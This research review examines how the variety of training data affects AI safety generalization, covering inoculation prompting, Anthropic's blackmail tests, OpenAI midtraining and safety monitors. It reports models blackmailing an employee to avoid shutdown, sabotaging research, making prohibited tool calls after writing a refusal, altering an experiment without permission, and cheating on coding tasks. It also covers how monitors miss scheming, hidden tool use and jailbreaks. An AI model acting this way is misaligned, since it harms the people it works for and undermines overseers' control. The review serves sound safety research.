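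Repeating the clean examples helped further, even when the repeats kept the inoculation prompt, but Dymkiewicz and colleagues got better results by varying the prompts. The full method also usually preserved the wanted trait better than plain inoculation, although the financial model used less technical vocabulary.

The unwanted trait remained, but it became harder to trigger by accident. After the full method, the model trained on French answers still scored 90.6 for capitals when given the exact inoculation prompt, but only 14.0 when the researchers worded the request for capitals differently.

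Varied prompts can also spread bad behaviour if their answers are bad. To simulate mistakes in choosing the clean examples, Dymkiewicz and colleagues replaced some of the clean answers with ones that showed the unwanted trait. Replacing 5% raised the average score from 22.4 to 29.7, although this affected only about 12 distinct examples. Replacing half raised it to 58.9, above the average for plain inoculation. The opposite mistake, leaving clean answers under the inoculation prompt, had little effect. Developers who use this method should therefore leave out any example they are unsure about.

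The method also reduced emergent misalignment, measured with 48 questions that Betley and colleagues had fixed in advance. Compared with plain inoculation, the rate fell from 28.5% to 12.6% after training on financial advice, from 11.0% to 2.1% for sports and from 29.3% to 10.6% for medicine. The financial figures are less certain because fewer than 40% of the answers after the full method were coherent enough to count.

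All these questions came with the prompt "You are a helpful assistant," so the lower rates do not show whether the models are still misaligned when prompts contain cues from the training data. According to Mai and Kaczér, Dymkiewicz and colleagues tested such cues in one setup, with inconclusive results.

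## Varied settings in safety training: Claude and safety monitors

A model can misbehave because its fine-tuning data cover too few settings, even if the data contain no harmful examples. Anthropic concluded that this had happened to its Claude 4 models. Almost all of their safety training was chat, which did not prepare them for situations where they could act through software tools. Varying the context around the same requests helped somewhat, but Anthropic's largest improvements came from changing the answers.

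### Blackmail in fictional tests

In 2025, Anthropic tested models from several developers in fictional ethical dilemmas. In the best-known test, a model reads company emails showing that the employee about to shut it down is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the employee in up to 96% of runs, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*. In two other tests, models could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

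*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) is a longer account of the same work and considers three explanations for this behaviour. Safety training might have encouraged it by accident, training for other skills might have produced it as a side effect, or gaps in safety training might have left the model to fall back on what it had learned in pretraining. The researchers settled on the third explanation, which resembles the finding that cognitive biases tend to follow the base model. On this view, Claude treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as AI characters in fiction often do.

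Some of their evidence supports a role for pretraining. In the sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude, so its good behaviour depended partly on a cue, as bad behaviour does in conditional misalignment. With later fine-tuning unchanged, training a base model on 14 million tokens of stories about well-behaved AIs also reduced misalignment, even though the stories were not about blackmail.

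The evidence against the other explanations is weaker. Kutasov and colleagues point out that misalignment fell during reinforcement learning instead of rising. But those runs used only environments meant to teach harmlessness, so they provide little evidence about the side effects of training for coding or other skills.

Other researchers have also found that refusals in chat may not carry over to tool use. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that access to working tools substantially increased violations, even with prompts that the model had refused in text-only chat. Sometimes the model wrote a refusal but still made the prohibited tool call.

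### Tools that the model never needs

To test whether more varied settings would help, Kutasov and colleagues trained an early version of Claude Sonnet 4 with reinforcement learning on several mixtures of safety prompts. The basic prompts covered many topics, but most consisted of a harmful request or an attempt to get around the model's safeguards, with a short system prompt or none. For the more varied mixtures, they added tool definitions and more diverse, complex system prompts to some of these but left the user's message unchanged.

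The tools were never useful for the request, and a human user was always present, so the new prompts were still quite unlike the blackmail test, but scores on the three tests improved faster with the varied prompts. The article calls the effect "small but significant" in its results section, but its introduction says that the training "substantially reduced" misalignment. The more cautious description fits the experiment better, because the reported difference is in how fast the scores improved.

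One possible reason unused tools help is that the list of tools had become a cue. If safety examples never include tools but coding tasks often do, a model can learn to complete any task that comes with tools, whatever it involves. Harmful requests with unused tools add the missing combination to the training data, much as translation prompts with "Please" do in the earlier example.

The experiment cannot confirm this explanation, because the tools and the system prompts changed together. The new system prompts were also more complex, and some described a situation in which helping with the harmful request would be acceptable, so the model faced harder decisions as well as different settings. A clearer test would keep the system prompts the same in both conditions and compare many tool lists with a single repeated list.

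### Better answers or more varied prompts?

The other experiments used supervised fine-tuning. Kutasov and colleagues first had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios similar to the tests, in which an AI with a strong goal could act unethically to achieve it. They kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model behaved well and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on them.

In a second version, the researchers added instructions to the system prompt when generating the answers, such as to think carefully about the role of AI agents and to oppose deception, then removed them before training. The resulting answers explained the model's ethical reasons more often, whereas many of the original answers had simply passed up the chance to misbehave.

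A third dataset reversed the roles by having a user face the dilemma and ask Claude for advice. In one example, a security architect for a power grid wants to let automated defences cut off more of the network without human approval. Claude declines to choose a threshold, explains why people should make that decision, and suggests ways to speed up approval. The table shows the average rate of misalignment on the three tests.

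| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Size in tokens | Misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, answers selected for good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, answers with better reasoning | about 29 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Ethical advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |
| Ethical advice, without the step that revises prompts | not stated | 2% |
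| Ethical advice, without the step that rewrites answers | not stated | 19% |

The difference between 15% and 3% is good evidence that answer quality matters, because the scenarios were of the same kind and the model behaved well in both sets of answers. Results were similar when the researchers cut every dataset to 8,000 transcripts. Worked reasoning in the answers also helped in the Sokoban experiments.

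The advice data are weak evidence for diversity, because moving the dilemma to a new setting achieved little by itself. These data matched the best test-like dataset with one twenty-eighth as many tokens, but Claude had also rewritten every answer to fit its constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should think and behave. Without this rewriting, misalignment was 19%, only three points below the original model's.

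The 2% result is more relevant to wording diversity. When revising the prompts, Claude tried to remove overused patterns, such as users introducing themselves by name. Skipping this step made no difference beyond the margin of error, but the prompts were already varied because they came from many combinations of ethical principles, request types and scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues did not try the same high-quality answers with only a few kinds of scenario, which would be needed to measure how much the variety contributed.

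The advice data did have an advantage that the table does not show, because the model trained on it had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on a broader automated assessment of Claude's behaviour. Training on test-like scenarios did not improve results on that assessment. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on test-like scenarios, almost never resorted to blackmail but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. After training on a narrow dataset, a model may therefore pass the test that revealed a problem while still having the problem in other situations.

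Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the original blackmail test, but the models may not behave well in every new setting. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) asked models to carry out an AI experiment they had earlier objected to. Five Claude models, from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.8, blocked or changed the experiment without permission in 2 to 13 of 20 runs each, although they always told the team. The researchers had searched for scenarios that produce failures, so these rates do not describe ordinary use.

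### Documents instead of demonstrations

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, combined with fictional stories about well-behaved AIs. In one experiment, this reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning. They found that documents resembling ordinary pretraining data, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, worked best. They believe the variety of formats was part of the reason.

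A similar attempt at OpenAI was much less successful. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes training one copy of a model similar to o4-mini on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) about AIs that choose the right action, and another copy on documents about AIs that choose the wrong one. After further training in reasoning, the two copies scored similarly on most realistic chat tests, and on average their scores on agent tasks did not differ significantly from those of a model trained without the documents.

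These documents also came in many formats, including news articles, lecture transcripts and film summaries, but they all described the same sort of scenario, and variety of format was not enough here. The two projects also differ in that OpenAI's model received no safety training and its documents did not describe a particular AI's character. Their results partly agree, because the model trained on good examples did better on blackmail, one of the two chat tests on which OpenAI's models clearly differed.

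### Hard cases and irrelevant features

Herd (2026), in *Broadening the training set for alignment*, argues that developers should broaden safety data both by adding new kinds of decisions and by varying features that should not affect a decision.

He illustrates this with a network that learns to recognise forks. If the training images show forks with three and five tines, a four-tined fork is new but lies between familiar examples. A six-tined fork lies outside the range, so the network may get it wrong. The remedy is to include such cases in the training data and decide how to label them. Varying the lighting or the pattern on the handle, by contrast, is meant to teach the network that these features don't matter.

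In one of Herd's hard cases for language models, a user argues that the model must copy itself outside its developer's control to prevent a disaster. In another, the model realises that it could influence people to run the world in ways nearly everyone would prefer. Developers would vary the length, details and context of each case. Herd presents this as a proposal and notes that little research has tested it directly on alignment.

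Anthropic's experiments cover parts of the proposal. The test-like scenarios added hard decisions, and the unused tools varied a feature that should have been irrelevant. Neither was enough by itself, and the answers mattered more than Herd's fork example suggests. An image of a fork needs only the right label, but two transcripts that show the same good decision can affect a model very differently.

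To make this distinction, developers also need to know which features are irrelevant. A list of unused tools should not change whether a model helps with a harmful request, but a system prompt that describes a legitimate purpose sometimes should. A model trained to ignore all such context would therefore refuse too often.

Herd sees another risk in adding hard decisions about a model's own goals to its training data. If most of the training rewards one kind of behaviour and a small part teaches the model to describe its goals differently, a model that reasons well might conclude that the description is false. This is a conjecture, but it gives developers a reason to check whether new safety data conflicts with the rest of the training mixture.

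### The same prompts with a different reward

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI separated the effect of prompts from the effect of rewards more clearly than Anthropic's experiments did. They replaced 5% of a standard reinforcement learning mixture with synthetic conversations. A language model wrote the conversations from descriptions of 15 traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction, and 12 subject areas, including health, law and engineering. Each conversation came with criteria for rewarding a good response.

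On 44 of 53 other evaluations, the new model did better than a model trained on the standard mixture with the same amount of computation. The average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for multiple comparisons, 30 improvements and 3 declines were statistically significant.

The researchers then trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction following. This model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, while the model rewarded for beneficial traits improved significantly on seven. Adding varied and difficult situations therefore had almost no effect unless the reward favoured the right behaviour in them.

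The new conversations did not have to cover varied subjects either. When all of them concerned health, the model improved on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health, with an average gain of 11.3 points across all 19. On impossible coding tasks, it avoided cheating in 40.0% of cases, up from 13.6%. This does not show that narrow data work better, because the 19 evaluations were a different set from the 53. The model also still practised many other tasks, since the remaining 95% of the training mixture was unchanged.

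More frequent refusals explain some of the improvement but not most of it. The refusal rate rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment evaluations and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday conversations. When the researchers counted only prompts that neither model refused, the new model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations. The gains were smaller on the 16 evaluations based on real user data, averaging 3.6 points, so the larger gains on artificial tests may overstate the benefit in ordinary use.

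### Monitors that meet an unfamiliar failure

Developers also train separate models, called monitors or guard models, to detect bad behaviour. A monitor estimates the probability that a conversation is unsafe. Like the assistant's training data, the monitor's training data cannot include every kind of failure.

Commercial monitors have already been trained on so many known failures that it is hard to find a new one to test them with. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) therefore trained their own monitors on about 85,000 conversations labelled safe or unsafe. They left seven kinds of failure out of the training data and used them as the test sets of their benchmark, MOOD. They set each monitor's threshold to flag 1% of safe conversations like those in training, then measured its recall, the share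 of unsafe conversations it caught.

A monitor based on Gemma 2 9B, a 9-billion-parameter open model from Google, caught 90.8% of unsafe conversations like those in training and an average of 31.3% across seven unfamiliar kinds of failure. The reported average of 38.8% is higher because it includes the familiar conversations.

Feng and colleagues then tested whether more diverse training data would help. They first trained seven monitors, each with one of the seven failures added to the original data. For each failure, they counted how many conversations were caught by at least one of the six monitors trained on the other failures. They then trained a single monitor on all six other failures together. If diversity has a benefit beyond the similarity between particular failures, the single monitor should catch more conversations than the six separate monitors combined.

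The table gives recall in per cent for the 9-billion-parameter model. The second column of figures shows the best result from any monitor trained on one other failure.

| Unfamiliar failure | Original data | Best with one other failure added | Caught by any of the six monitors | One monitor trained on all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3 | 59.9 | 68.6 | 61.2 |
| False claims about tool use | 0.6 | 28.4 | 28.4 | 30.7 |
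| Hidden tool use | 2.8 | 20.8 | 23.5 | 40.7 |
| Insecure code | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| Scheming | 37.1 | 57.5 | 58.4 | 81.6 |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9 | 56.1 | 58.8 | 58.2 |
| Manipulating the user | 82.7 | 87.0 | 90.7 | 88.5 |
| Average | 31.3 | 44.3 | 47.0 | 51.8 |

Training on all six together helped greatly with scheming and hidden tool use, but made little difference or hurt performance on most of the others. The results also varied between models. Across six base models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, the single monitor trained on all six beat the six separate ones in 19 of 42 comparisons. Feng and colleagues conclude that developers should not rely on diverse data alone.

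That conclusion is reasonable, but the comparison understates the benefit because each of the six monitors may wrongly flag a different 1% of safe conversations. Together they could flag up to 6%, while the single monitor flags only 1%. Compared with the original training data, the more diverse data raised recall in 37 of the 42 cases and lowered it in three. Recall for scheming rose from 14–42% to 69–82%. The largest drop was from 72.0% to 68.6%, for manipulation with the smallest Gemma model. Some of the gains could come from the larger number of unsafe examples rather than their variety.

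The gains on tool use may also come from a monitor learning to flag any conversation with tools. The added examples of deception with tools were all unsafe, and the safe conversations used to set the threshold were ordinary chats. Such a monitor would therefore do well on these tests without raising its measured rate of false alarms. Testing it on safe conversations with tools would show whether this had happened.

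Feng and colleagues propose combining the monitor with detectors that flag unfamiliar conversations. One measures how surprising the text is to a language model trained on safe conversations. Another measures how far the monitor's internal activations are from those that safe conversations produce. With both detectors, average recall on the seven failures rose from 31.3% to 39.2%. Recall was higher with the more diverse data, but the detectors need no examples of other failures.

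Their drawback is that they can flag harmless conversations for being unfamiliar. With the activation-based detector, the monitor flagged 98.4% of safe conversations translated into Swahili. Adding 20 safe Swahili conversations to the detector's training data reduced this to 7.6% without lowering average recall. As with the counterexamples in earlier cases, someone had to notice the mistake before it could be corrected.

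### Why safe behaviour may need more examples

Safe behaviour may transfer to new tasks less easily than the skill to carry them out. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) trained agents to imitate either a safe teacher or one that ignored safety. They tested simple mathematical systems, a simulated drone, and a Llama 3.2 model that handled customer records. In all three settings, the agents imitated both teachers about equally well on the training tasks, but on new tasks they had much more trouble imitating the safe teacher than the other one.

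Their explanation concerns how quickly the correct behaviour changes from one task to another. With f(V) for the correct behaviour in task V, they measure this by the Lipschitz constant,

Lip(f) = sup ‖f(V₁) − f(V₂)‖ / ‖V₁ − V₂‖

where sup means the largest value over all pairs of different tasks, and the double bars measure size. If two tasks are 0.1 apart and the constant is 2, the correct behaviours can differ by at most 0.2. If the constant is 50, they can differ by as much as 5, so a familiar task may be a poor guide to a very similar new one. For a class of linear control systems, Slutzky and colleagues prove that under certain conditions the constant can be arbitrarily larger when the controller must also withstand the worst possible disturbances.

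The proof does not cover language models, and a worst-case constant may not describe typical tasks. Slutzky and colleagues conclude that more training on a limited set of tasks may not be enough. Task diversity still has a role in their argument, since a larger constant means that training tasks must lie closer together. The health experiment at OpenAI is more encouraging, perhaps because honesty requires much the same behaviour in medicine and programming, whereas avoiding harm through tools can depend on details that differ with every task, such as which records an agent may share and with whom.
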